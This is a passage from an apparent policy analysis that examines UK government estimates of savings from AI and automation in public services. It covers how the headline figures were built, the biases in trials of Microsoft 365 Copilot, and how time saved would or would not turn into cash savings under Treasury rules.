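GDS calls the £23.7 billion the total impact of AI and automation on the wider public sector, but the figure covers only health, education and the police. It includes nothing for councils, social care or the armed forces. At £40,000 per person, the implied costs would pay for about 2.1 million people, roughly a third of the public workforce. The £23.7 billion is therefore too low a total for the wider public sector, even on its own assumptions.

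The shares of tasks that AI could automate look high for the kind of work involved. Education has the highest share, slightly above the 30% of civil service tasks that the job-advert study counted as highly exposed. It is hard to see why AI could automate more of a school's work than of a government office's. Lesson planning, marking and reports to parents might explain some of the difference, and the estimate may include school and university administrators, but GDS did not explain the figure.

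*Assessing the Burden of Clinical Documentation*, a report cited in the same guidance, found that NHS clinicians in England spend nearly a third of their working hours on documentation. If AI didn't speed up their other work, automating 25% of their tasks would mean removing about three quarters of that documentation, and clinicians would still have to read and correct whatever the software wrote. Administrators' work is easier to automate, which would raise the average. So 25% is possible for health as a whole, but it is close to the upper limit.

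Some of this time may be unpaid. The research behind the report lists 3.5 hours a week on clinical documentation, 62 minutes a day searching for information and 3.2 hours a week on documentation out of hours. Over a five-day week, that comes to almost 12 hours, more than a quarter of it outside normal hours. If clinicians aren't paid for that part, ending it would improve their lives but wouldn't give the NHS any extra paid time.

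The comparison with the Treasury's figures needs some care because departments reported one year's gains, while the GDS estimates are for an annual benefit at some unspecified later date. If the health service found £6.4 billion of new, lasting efficiencies every year, its annual benefit would pass £13.6 billion in the third year. The reported amounts also cover everything from cheaper purchasing to better rotas. But even if AI were responsible for all the gains, education would need more than seven years at its 2025–26 rate to reach £7.5 billion.

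### The £1.5 billion from putting services online

GDS made a separate estimate for channel shift. It counted more than 7,100 government services and found that 68% consist of a form to download and post. Most of these have very few users. Of the remaining 32%, 53% offer an online route. GDS estimated that fully digitising all the services would save £1.5 billion a year.

It had data on costs and online take-up for only some of the services, so it used a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a method for adding up quantities that are uncertain. In general, such a simulation goes through four steps:

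1. From the services with good data, the analyst works out how much costs and take-up vary.
2. For each service without data, a computer picks values at random from that range.
3. It adds up the savings for all the services to get one possible total.
4. It repeats the second and third steps thousands of times, which gives a spread of totals.

Unlike multiplying by an average, simulation shows the analyst how much the total might vary. If 90% of the simulated totals fell between £1.2 billion and £1.8 billion, for example, a reader would know roughly how far to trust the central estimate. GDS gave only a single figure, £1.5 billion, with no range.

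The simulation also can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. Departments are more likely to have good data on large, well-run services than on small ones, such as a form that forty people post each year. If small services cost more per transaction, or are harder to move online, random draws from the large ones will repeat the same error thousands of times. This is the office-worker problem again, but less serious, because a tax form and a licence application have more in common than a caseworker and a nurse.

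GDS assumed that no more than 90% of transactions would ever move online, because some people can't or won't use the internet. That limit is sensible, since 88.9% of responses to the 2021 census came in online and about 10% of adults don't use the internet. Raising it to 100% would add £166 million a year to the estimate, or about £17 million for each percentage point. The Good Things Foundation, a digital inclusion charity, estimated that getting more people online is worth an average of £21 million per point to government. The two figures are close enough to give some reassurance about the order of magnitude.

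The £1.5 billion and £4 billion in Clark's letter are both estimated savings from channel shift, but the larger figure covers the entire public sector, including councils and hospitals. In a worked example in the GDS guidance, an online transaction costs 25p, a phone call £4 and a letter £8. Moving 10,000 calls and 10,000 letters online therefore saves £115,000, or £5.75 per transaction. At that rate, saving £1.5 billion would require moving about 260 million transactions a year, and saving £4 billion would require moving about 700 million. The central government services on the Alan Turing Institute's list handle around a billion transactions a year in total, and people already carry out many of them online. So £1.5 billion is plausible for central government, but most of the £4 billion would have to come from outside central government or from transactions that cost far more than £8 to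 handle.

### Why the totals don't add up

| Estimate | Who and what it covers | Method | Share of public spending | Costs deducted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £45 billion, DSIT, 2025 | Whole public sector; automation, channel shift, fraud and error | Results from part of the workforce, scaled up | 4% (7% at the upper bound) | No |
| £23.7 billion, Government Digital Service, 2026 | Health, education and police; AI and automation | Share of tasks automated in each service | 2% | No |
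| £6.3 billion, Government Digital Service, 2026 | Civil service; AI | Language model scores of job adverts | 0.5% | No |
| £1.5 billion, Government Digital Service, 2026 | More than 7,100 government services; channel shift | Monte Carlo simulation | 0.1% | No |

The £23.7 billion and the £6.3 billion add up to £30 billion, so the remaining £6 billion of the original £36 billion may be roughly what councils and the rest of the public sector would save. But the £6.3 billion comes from a newer method that counts a highly exposed task as wholly saved, and GDS hasn't explained how it chose the shares of tasks for the other three services. If both estimates are too high in the same way, adding them makes the error bigger.

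Think tanks have reached similar totals. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* estimated that the UK could save up to £40 billion a year with the technology then available, close to the £34 billion, after costs, in the institute's study of the public sector workforce. Agreement between separate teams is less reassuring when they use similar methods. An analyst who has a language model score a list of tasks for exposure to AI, then multiplies the result by a pay bill of more than £200 billion, will get tens of billions of pounds from almost any reasonable score.

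### No date and no price

Clark's letter set no "specific timeframe for realisation" and said only that the savings would come over the long term. Their value today depends heavily on when they arrive. If officials discount future benefits at 3.5% a year, £45 billion that arrives in ten years is worth £32 billion today. If it takes twenty years, it is worth £23 billion. Without a date, there is also no point at which the government can be shown to have missed the figure.

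The cost was just as uncertain. Jones told the Lords that the savings would need "substantial, bespoke investment" and that the department was still working out how much the most promising areas would require. The public sector was already spending over £26 billion a year on digital technology. If achieving the £45 billion meant spending 50% more, the extra £13 billion a year would cancel almost 30% of the benefit. Nobody has published an estimate against which to check that 50% assumption.

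Jones also promised a more detailed method "in due course", and Clark wrote that GDS was working with academics and intended to publish peer-reviewed findings. The study of job adverts by Ledingham and colleagues fits that description. It is far more open than anything published about the £45 billion, but it covers only the civil service. The extrapolation to the rest of the public sector, which produces most of the estimated savings, still rests on a few sentences from ministers.

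### "Of course it is a guess"

Laura Gilbert, who set up the government's Incubator for AI, had seen how officials produced some of the numbers. She told MPs in March 2025 that the method was "perfectly good" and the result a reasonable guess, "but of course it is a guess", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). She added that several organisations had reached roughly the same figure. Gilbert knew the subject well but wasn't neutral, because by then she ran an AI programme for the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology and still advised DSIT one day a week.

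More usefully, she said that some savings are much easier to achieve than others. Some are large and easy, because many people do the same task and the new tool doesn't depend on old systems. After those comes what she called a long tail, in which a team might work for a year and a half to save 1%. That team could be doing something more valuable, so a sensible government would stop well before it had pursued every saving. She did not expect anyone ever to announce that the £45 billion had been saved.

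Adding up every task that AI could do assumes that the last billion in savings is as easy to get as the first. If each further saving costs more than the one before, the best amount to aim for is less than the technical maximum, and possibly much less. Gilbert would have preferred a list of 15 to 25 specific projects for the current government, each with its own evaluation, which would produce a smaller total that someone could check.

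Richard Pope, the first product manager of the GOV.UK website, told the same hearing that it is hard to put a paper service online without saving money. But he said that projects set up to save money tend to produce services that don't work well for the public. He recommended starting small and letting the savings follow, as the team behind Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, eventually did. He also wondered whether ministers had "slightly painted themselves into a corner with AI", and pointed to new planning software for councils that had saved officers a lot of time and, as far as he knew, contained no AI.

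Onwurah welcomed Clark's letter but was concerned that the estimates had no timetable and relied partly on "extrapolations and assumptions". In June 2026 her committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, went further and dismissed the figure as hype. One of its reasons was that officials will produce more optimistic projections if they see that these earn more credit than honest results.

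Defenders of the £45 billion figure can fairly argue that a government has to decide where to look for savings before it has good data. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can still show that automating routine work matters more than putting the remaining forms online, since automation is worth nine times as much in DSIT's breakdown. The figure was good enough for that purpose but much less suitable for setting budgets, and the Treasury did not use it to set them.

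The government replied to the committee in October 2026. The committee's summary of that response, in UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), doesn't mention the £45 billion. It reports that the government cannot publish yearly figures for what departments and public bodies spend on digital transformation, because its financial systems don't allow it. The government said it would consider how to improve this "over time". Until those figures are available, nobody can calculate the net benefit, even if the £45 billion estimate is correct.

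## Measuring time saved in trials

Estimates built from job tasks have to assume how much time AI saves, while trials try to measure it by giving the tool to some staff. Most of the British trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It drafts text, summarises meetings and searches a user's files. The headline savings range from about 12 to 43 minutes a day, and much of the difference probably comes from how the organisers chose the users and measured the time saved.

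A trial has to establish who actually used the tool, what they used it for, how long similar people take over the same work without it, and whether the office produced more or better work as a result. Most trials stop before the last of these, which matters most to a budget. Researchers have several ways of measuring the effect, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

- **Self-reported minutes.** Users estimate how much time the tool saves them on a typical day. They have to compare their day with one that never happened.
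- **Diaries.** Users record each task soon after doing it. They have less to remember, but still guess how long the task would have taken without the tool.
- **System logs.** The software counts who used the tool and how often. Logs are reliable about use but give no information about time saved.
- **Timed tasks.** An observer times people with and without the tool, and somebody marks the results without knowing which are which. The tasks are short and artificial.
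- **Output per worker.** The office counts cases closed or letters sent, to an acceptable standard, per paid hour. This captures checking, corrections and wasted minutes, but it only works for jobs with countable results.

### The 26 minutes

The largest British civil service trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Twelve organisations, including the tax authority and the Home Office, shared 20,000 licences. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports a saving of 26 minutes per user per day.

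The figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial, which had no comparison group. Just over a third of licence holders (7,115 people) answered the survey, choosing from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the midpoint of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the answers. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving more than half an hour.

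Ministers presented the result as the equivalent of giving 1,130 people a full year back, every year. The government didn't publish the calculation, but a working year of 230 days reproduces it:

1. 26 minutes × 230 days is about 100 hours, or 13 working days per person.
2. 13 days × 20,000 people is 260,000 days.
3. 260,000 ÷ 230 is 1,130 person-years.

The UK government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, slightly understated the result. It described the saving of 13 working days as nearly two working weeks, but it is more than two and a half. The error seems to come from dividing by seven days a week instead of five.

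The second step is the weak one. It assumes that the 12,885 people who didn't answer the survey saved as much time as those who did. The logs give reason to doubt that. Only about 80% of licence holders were active users, which meant using Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days, whereas just 2% of survey respondents had never used it. The total changes a great deal with the assumption about everyone else:

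| Who saved time | Person-years |
| --- | --- |
| All 20,000 saved 13 days | 1,130 |
| The 80% who were active saved 13 days, the rest nothing | 900 |
| Respondents saved 13 days, other active users half as much | 650 |
| Respondents saved 13 days, everyone else nothing | 400 |

Every row still takes the respondents' own estimates at face value and assumes that a saving reported after three months would continue all year.

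### The same tool in one department

The Department for Business and Trade took part in that trial with 1,000 licences and also ran its own, more thorough evaluation. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) combines logs, diaries, interviews and timed tasks. About 70% of the department's users were volunteers, and it chose the other 30% at random.

The logs showed light use. In an average week 64% of licence holders used Copilot, but on an average working day only 30% did. Each user averaged 72 actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. Monthly adoption can therefore be 80% even if most licence holders don't use Copilot on a typical day.

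For the diaries, 300 people recorded every task they used Copilot for in one week, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The analysts made two corrections that other trials left out, counting the time spent as a loss if the user threw the output away or did the task only because Copilot was there. These corrections reduced the estimated saving from brainstorming from 2.1 hours per task to 0.5, and changed the estimate for generating images from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

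The department published savings per task but no daily total. Multiplying each task's average saving by the number of diary entries gives a total of about 1,400 hours for the week, or 56 minutes per person per day. The analysts' corrections for unused output and extra work reduce this by more than half, to about 600 hours, or 24 minutes per person per day.

What remains is close to 26 minutes, which gives the cross-government figure some support, at least for the sort of person who returns a diary. But both figures depend on users' guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken. The timed tasks were a check on those guesses:

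| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Only six people with Copilot and five without took part, so one unusually quick or slow person could change a row of the table. Still, the Excel result casts some doubt on self-reported savings. People who kept diaries believed Copilot saved them more than half an hour on each piece of data analysis, but observed participants with Copilot took longer and made more mistakes than those without it. They produced slides faster but much less accurately, and a survey that asked only about time saved would have missed that loss of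 quality.

The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, but the trial left the question open. Productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the analysts collected little data on it. Much of the evidence came from six colleagues without Copilot, who had noticed no improvement in the people who had it.

### Comparing users with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave Copilot to 3,549 head office staff between October 2024 and March 2025. It then surveyed 1,716 of them and 2,535 staff without licences. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports that users saved an average of 19 minutes a day. The department calculated this with regression, a statistical method that compares people while allowing for differences such as grade, age and job.

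The comparison group is an improvement, but the 19 minutes is hard to interpret. It is an average over eight tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, not a total for the day. The estimates for the separate tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes and add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of the working day. Users reported saving much less, about 37 minutes a day if we apply the cross-government trial's midpoint rule to their answers.

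The estimated time saved also depends on whether the model controls for interest in AI. With up to six other controls, such as grade, age and job, the estimate stayed between 10 and 12 minutes per task. It rose to 19 when the analysts added interest in AI. The department argues that enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison hides some of what Copilot saves them. That is possible, but the survey asked people about their interest before the trial only after they had used the tool for months, and a good experience may have coloured their memory. Few non-users were as interested in AI as the users, which also left the model with little basis for comparison. The trial supports a positive effect, but there is real doubt about whether it is nearer 10 or 20 minutes per task.

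HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, addressed the volunteer problem more directly by allocating 3,000 licences at random. After HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey, participants' reported savings came to 2–3% of their week, or about 60 minutes, according to Collab365 Spaces' summary, *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. That is about 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure. Random allocation made the users representative of the department, but they still estimated their own time savings, so the trial could not show whether HMRC got more done.

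HMRC had already decided to expand its use of Copilot. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that the department began rolling out 32,000 licences in October 2025, rising to 50,000, after a pilot projected savings of two million hours a year. Spread over 50,000 people, that is 40 hours a year each, or a little under an hour a week, so the two HMRC results are at least consistent.

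### Forty-three minutes in the NHS

The highest figure has the weakest support. In October 2025 the UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* announced that a Copilot pilot with more than 30,000 staff in 90 NHS organisations had found savings of 43 minutes a day, but it gave no method. It also said a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month, including 83,333 hours of note-taking. The NHS holds about a million Teams meetings a month, and saving five minutes in each of a million meetings would come to 83,333 hours, so the note-taking figure looks like an assumed saving per meeting multiplied by the number of meetings.

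The two headline figures, 43 minutes saved per person each working day and 400,000 hours saved a month, are also inconsistent. The release bases its cost savings on 100,000 users, but 400,000 hours a month across that many people is four hours each, or about 12 minutes a working day. Saving 43 minutes each would add up to 400,000 hours with about 28,000 users, which is roughly the size of the pilot.

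Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, citing the magazine Private Eye, reports that a freedom of information request later traced the 43 minutes to 86 case studies that the participating organisations had nominated as successes. The consultancy Accenture, which sells Copilot implementation, wrote the report, and elsewhere it gave savings of 33 minutes a day and of four hours a month. This account is second-hand and comes from a critic of Microsoft's marketing, but the four hours match the arithmetic above. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* still cited the 43 minutes in June 2026, when it announced Copilot for 505,000 staff.

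| Trial | Who got Copilot | Basis of the figure | Minutes a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NHS | 30,000 staff | Nominated case studies | 43 |
| DWP | 3,549 volunteers and nominees | Users' estimates | 37 (calculated) |
| Cross-government | 20,000 staff | Users' estimates | 26 |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 staff, mostly volunteers | Corrected diaries | 24 (calculated) |
| DWP | 3,549 volunteers and nominees | Comparison with non-users | 19 (average per task) |
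| HMRC | 3,000 staff chosen at random | Users' estimates, adjusted | 12 |

Staff in these organisations do different work, so study design can't explain all the variation in the results. But trials with stricter methods found smaller savings, and for a large office workforce using the 2024 or 2025 versions of Copilot, a saving of 10 to 25 minutes a day is a more reasonable expectation than 43.

### Biases that raise the figure

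Volunteers tend to be keener on AI than their colleagues. At DWP, interest in Copilot was by far the largest measured difference between users and non-users. The Department for Business and Trade found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and randomly chosen users, which is some evidence against a large bias. However, only 18% of its diaries came from the random group, about 54 people, and a sample that small could easily miss such a bias.

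People who give up on a tool are less likely to fill in a survey about it. Australia's government-wide trial of Copilot distributed more than 5,765 licences between January and June 2024, mostly to staff who had volunteered. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* draws on 1,556 survey replies from before people used the tool and 831 from afterwards. If the people missing from the second survey had lost interest in Copilot, the later answers are too favourable.

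Respondents may want to keep their Copilot licence. In the cross-government trial, 82% of users didn't want to go back to working without Copilot. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 77% were extremely interested in an extension, and the department acknowledges that this could have influenced the time savings people reported.

It is harder to tell whether novelty raises or lowers the measured savings. People use a new tool more at first, so a survey in the first month would measure use near its peak. At the Department for Business and Trade, half of licence holders used Copilot on the busiest day in early October, but an average of 30% used it on working days over the whole pilot. But people also waste time trying out a new tool, which reduces the savings.

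When users estimate a saving, they may also leave out the time they spend checking the output. Diarists spent less time checking in 51% of email tasks, but more in 30% of presentation tasks and 29% of code reviews. Users also miss some errors, and nobody's estimate will include the time a colleague later spends correcting them. In the same diaries, 22% of people had noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact and 43% had not, but there is no way to know how many of the 43% had missed it.

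Even correctly measured time savings can be too scattered for an organisation to use. At DWP, 89% of users said they had put the saved time into other work, while some staff interviewed at the Department for Business and Trade had used it for training or a lunchtime walk. Family doctors in focus groups for the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* mainly used the time to rest and to cut unpaid or late hours, rather than to offer the extra appointments policymakers hope for.

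Trials of AI note-taking in hospitals and surgeries show why the choice of measure matters. In a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites, software that transcribed consultations and drafted notes increased direct interaction with patients during appointments by 23.5%, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits*. Direct interaction is closer to a result that patients would notice than a clinician's guess at minutes saved. But the Nuffield Trust's *Ambient voice technology in health care* concludes that researchers know much less about the effects of reduced documentation than about the reduction itself.

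### Why trials may find too little

The Australian Treasury's trial had several handicaps that would hide a real benefit. *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) describes how the Treasury gave Copilot to 218 staff for 14 weeks in mid-2024 and surveyed them and their managers. Most participants used the tool no more than two or three times a week. They struggled to find time to learn it, and some gave up when it fell short of their high expectations. Security restrictions also made it less capable than AI tools they had used elsewhere. The evaluators saw improvements in basic tasks such as taking minutes, but no clear evidence of better work outcomes. They didn't measure time saved, so the trial doesn't show whether the tool failed or staff used it too little to benefit.

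Training seems to help. At the Department for Business and Trade, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were significantly more satisfied, although this may be because keen people practise more. Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* estimates that people need up to 11 weeks to start forming a habit. Microsoft has an interest in longer trials, but if the estimate is right, most users were still learning when the department held its diary week in November.

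In all these trials, offices added Copilot to existing routines. A caseworker could draft a letter faster, but the letter still went through the same approvals. *Copilot comes to Canberra*, by Nous Group, a consultancy that worked on the Australian government-wide evaluation, argues that the full benefits probably won't appear until AI becomes part of key workflows. That is plausible, though consultancies have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell workflow redesign.

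Measuring only time saved can miss other benefits. Staff with dyslexia, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or hearing loss described some of the largest improvements in the British trials. One user with a hearing disability could relax enough in meetings to take a sip of water and not miss anything.

### From the assistants of 2024 to the agents of 2026

AI software has changed faster than trials have produced evidence about it. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), which covers another AI tool, came out in September 2026, eighteen months after the trial ended. By then NHS organisations were getting software for building *agents*, which carry out a series of steps, such as looking up a record, completing a form and preparing a reply. The few people who tried early agents in the cross-government trial found that the agents had difficulty identifying which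 documents their answers came from.

Of the trial results, the savings on particular tasks probably apply least to later years. A few people's poor results with Copilot in Excel in 2024 would be a weak reason to reject AI for data analysis in 2026. Savings already varied widely between types of work. In a separate trial, more than 1,000 government developers and engineers estimated that AI coding assistants saved them 56 minutes a day, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. That is more than double the figure for general office work, though the evaluators warned that respondents may have been too optimistic.

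The biases should carry over to trials of agents almost unchanged, because they come from how people volunteer, remember and answer surveys. But asking staff how many minutes the AI saved them that day is less useful with agents. If an agent prepares a whole case and an official only reviews it, the question has no sensible answer. The department needs to count finished cases and all the staff time spent on them, including reviewing the agent's work and fixing its mistakes.

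### A trial that a department could run

A department with a few hundred people doing similar work could get a much better answer than most of these trials did, without a large research budget:

1. Choose one job with countable results, such as deciding licence applications. Before starting, commit to one main measure, for example correct decisions per paid hour.
2. Record everyone's output for eight weeks before anybody gets the tool.
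3. Draw lots. Half the staff get the tool and training at once, and the other half get them five months later. Promise that nobody's access depends on what they report.
4. Ignore the first 12 weeks, while people learn, and measure the following eight.
5. Compare everyone in the first group with everyone in the second, including people who never opened the tool. This gives the gain per licence, which is what the department pays for.
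6. Ask an experienced official to mark a random sample of decisions from both groups without knowing which is which, and count the cases that staff later have to reopen.
7. Use logs and a short diary to find out why the result came out as it did.

The number of people needed depends on how small a gain the department wants to detect. A standard approximation is:

*people in each group = 15.7 × (spread ÷ gain)² × (1 − r²)*

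The spread is the standard deviation of output between staff, as a percentage of average output. The letter r is the correlation between a person's output before and during the trial. The constant 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose the spread is 20% and r is 0.7. If staff saved 26 minutes a day and spent all of it on extra cases, output would rise by about 6%, and the department would need about 90 people in each group. Saving 12 minutes a day would raise output by about 2.8% and require about 410 people in each group. If colleagues share work, the department should randomly assign whole teams, which requires more people. With only 20 people in each group, a trial could reliably detect only gains of about 13% or more, equivalent to saving at least 50 minutes a day.

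## Turning saved time into money

The 26 minutes a day saved in the cross-government Copilot trial would lower a budget only if managers acted on the saving, and only some of their options release cash.

### Where a saved hour can go

| What the department does with the time | Does it release cash? |
| --- | --- |
| Buys less overtime, agency work or contracting | Yes, almost at once |
| Leaves vacancies unfilled | Yes, as people leave |
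| Abolishes posts | Yes, after paying people to go |
| Avoids hiring that it would otherwise need | Only if its budget already included the new posts |
| Produces more or better work | No |
| Nothing that anyone can measure | No |

Overtime and agency work are the easiest to cut because a department buys them by the hour. A team whose members each save half an hour a day can cancel its Saturday shift, but it still has to pay their full salaries.

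The civil service has mostly relied on not replacing people who leave. The number of people joining fell by more than 30% in the year to March 2025, according to *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), an annual study of the civil service by the Institute for Government, a think tank. Growth in staff numbers slowed to 1%, taking the total to 520,440, because fewer people joined rather than because more left. But vacancies appear where people resign, which may not be where AI has saved time. The institute calls recruitment freezes a blunt tool and notes that departments always have to replace some critical skills.

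Abolishing posts is more precise but costs money up front. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent economic research body, estimates that the £150 million the government has set aside for exit schemes could save about £100 million a year in pay. The schemes would take about 18 months to pay for themselves, or longer if the best staff left.

Avoided hiring causes the most confusion. Suppose an office expects more cases next year and would need ten extra staff, but AI lets the existing team cope. The office can give money back only if the Treasury had already funded the ten posts. The College of Policing's *Appendix* (2026), a guide to classifying benefits for police forces, therefore lists cost avoidance as non-cash-releasing.

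Even when automation removes posts, the pay bill may not shrink. The number of civil servants in the two most junior administrative grades has fallen from more than 224,000 in 2010 to 119,000 now. The Institute for Government attributes some of the change in grades to automation. Over the same period, the number of people in Grades 6 and 7, just below the senior civil service, more than doubled, and in 2025 the service as a whole was 35% larger than at its low point in 2016. Brexit and the pandemic explain much of that growth, but departments still did not keep the savings from having fewer clerks.

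### What the Treasury counts

HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) sets the rules for reporting savings in central government. It has four categories:

- **Cash-releasing savings** are cashable ones, such as the heating bill for a half-empty building that a department gives up.
- **Monetisable non-cash-releasing savings** have a value in pounds but leave the budget unchanged.
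- **Quantifiable but non-monetisable benefits** are measurable but have no effect on the department's own finances, such as less traffic after roadworks finish early.
- **Qualitative benefits** include a public that is happier with the service.

The framework's example of the second category could be an AI project. Ten people handle 100 customer queries an hour, and a new IT system lets them handle 150. If the department keeps all ten, it has a non-cash saving. If it still needs to answer only 100 queries an hour, it could do so with seven people and turn the other three's pay into a cash saving. The Treasury therefore calls the distinction between the two categories "one of choice".

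That is true in principle, but the choice exists only when the saving is large and concentrated. In this example, each person's output rises by half. If it rose by 6%, about what saving 26 minutes a day would allow, the team would still need nine and a half people.

Savings in either of the first two categories must be net of costs, last beyond the first year and leave performance no worse. They must also have happened already, and the department must be able to defend them to an auditor. Cancelling a project doesn't count as an efficiency, because the public gets less. Time savings that staff estimate for themselves in a survey would be unlikely to meet these requirements.

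The Treasury accepts that Scout, the government's AI tool for reviewing large projects, could produce savings of either kind because it has cut review time by about half. It doesn't count GRIP, the government's reporting platform for the same projects, because GRIP improves decisions but doesn't measurably free up anyone's time.

The rules leave departments some room to overstate their savings. If a department replaces an insecure system and chooses a more expensive version that also saves staff time, it need only deduct the extra cost from the saving. This is reasonable accounting, but it lets the department decide how much of a project's cost to count against the saving, and the framework allows that amount to be "none or negligible".

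The framework also has a scale for how far a cash saving has progressed, from level 0, where there is an idea and a rough profile of the savings, to level 5, where actual spending has fallen. The £45 billion figure barely reaches level 0 because it has no dates attached.

### The sum for the civil service

A full calculation uses this formula:

*net saving = (hours saved × adoption × share released × hourly cost) − (licences and usage fees + integration + checking + error correction + training + redundancy)*

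*Adoption* is the share of staff who use the tool, and the *share released* is the share of saved time that the department turns into cash. Most published estimates leave out the share released and everything after the minus sign.

Twenty-six minutes is 5.9% of a 7.4-hour day. That share of the civil service's pay bill of about £21 billion is worth roughly £1.2 billion a year gross, or about a fifth of the £6.3 billion that GDS modelled from job adverts.

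To get from there to a net figure, the table below uses approximate inputs, several of them simply assumed:

- Adoption is 80%, the share of licence holders in the trial who were active in a given month.
- The lower release rate is 17%, the share of its £6.3 billion that the Government Digital Service classed as cost reductions. The higher rate is 50%, about what the office in this report's opening example managed.
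- A licence costs £20 per person per month, including any usage fees. This is an assumed price, and a department should substitute its own.
- Integration and support cost £40 million a year, and training costs £100 per person. Both are assumptions.
- Checking and correcting the tool's output takes back a tenth of the released time, another assumption.
- Every £1 of annual pay released costs £1.50 in exit payments, the ratio implied by the IFS estimate. The table spreads exit payments and training over five years.

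| £ million a year | 17% released | 50% released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved if everyone used the tool | 1,230 | 1,230 |
| Time saved at 80% adoption | 984 | 984 |
| Pay released | 167 | 492 |
| Licences and usage fees | −125 | −125 |
| Integration and support | −40 | −40 |
| Checking and error correction | −17 | −49 |
| Training | −10 | −10 |
| Exit payments | −50 | −148 |
| **Net cash saving** | **−75** | **120** |

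So a tool that saves £1.2 billion of staff time could cost the government £75 million a year or save it £120 million, depending mainly on what managers do with the time. The higher release rate would mean losing about 12,000 posts. For comparison, the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business and Trade have announced plans to cut 2,700 jobs between them.

On these assumptions, departments that make exit payments must release about 30% of the saved time to break even in cash. If they can release the time entirely by not replacing people who leave, 20% is enough. The break-even rate with exit payments rises to 64% if staff save 12 minutes a day, as in the tax authority's randomised trial, instead of 26.

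Some of the inputs understate the savings. Abolishing a post also saves pension and National Insurance contributions. Including these at the maximum of 40% of salary would double the higher result to about £240 million but leave the lower one slightly negative. Current tools may also save more time than the 2024 version of Copilot did. If they saved 52 minutes a day, the break-even rate would fall to 15%. But the calculation also overstates savings by assuming that prison officers and border guards would save as much time as office workers. Operational delivery, which includes both groups, accounts for 54% of civil servants. A department would do better to buy licences only for people with plenty of suitable work.

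The tool can still be worth buying if the cash result is negative. At the lower release rate, staff would have over £800 million worth of time for other work, although that time wouldn't give a finance minister any money to spend.

Real programmes have a similar gap between gross and net. The Office for Value for Money's *10 Year Efficiency Projections* (2025) sets out the expected costs and savings of several investments, including new digital services at HMRC that will automate routine tasks and use AI to predict compliance risks:

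| HMRC digital services, £ million | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | Each year to 2035–36 | Ten-year total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 114 | 202 | 165 | 124 | 0 | 605 |
| Gross efficiencies | 11 | 34 | 74 | 79 | 80 | 678 |
| Net | −103 | −168 | −91 | −45 | 80 | 73 |

The programme doesn't recover its costs until the tenth year. If we discount the costs and savings at 3.5% a year, the £73 million gain becomes a small loss, although the savings should continue after the tenth year and taxpayers should get a better service throughout. HMRC expects the programme to pay for itself eventually, but it wouldn't produce net savings in time for a chancellor who needed them before the next election.

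Other programmes appear to offer much better returns. The same document projects that investing £1.5 billion in NHS technology will produce £3.4 billion of gross efficiencies over the decade, with a net gain from the second year.

### How UK budgets treat the claims

In April 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the Spring Statement, or the official forecast published with it, had included the £45 billion. In a reply reproduced on Parallel Parliament, Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, described the sum as "long-term potential benefits" and said that judging the fiscal effects of policy was a matter for the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent forecaster. He didn't answer yes or no. The Treasury described the figure in much the same way three months later, when an MP asked why the Spending Review had left it out.

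The reluctance makes sense because a government can spend a saving once it is in a forecast. If the saving doesn't materialise, the government has to borrow, raise taxes or cut something else. Forecasters also can't assign an undated estimate to a particular year.

The Spending Review used a smaller figure. In HM Treasury's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025), departments promised annual gains, after deducting investment, of £13.8 billion by 2028–29, or 4% of their day-to-day budgets. The NHS accounts for £8.95 billion of that and will reinvest all of it in treating patients. The other £4.9 billion includes some non-cash savings, such as those in police forces, which are part of the Home Office's £533 million.

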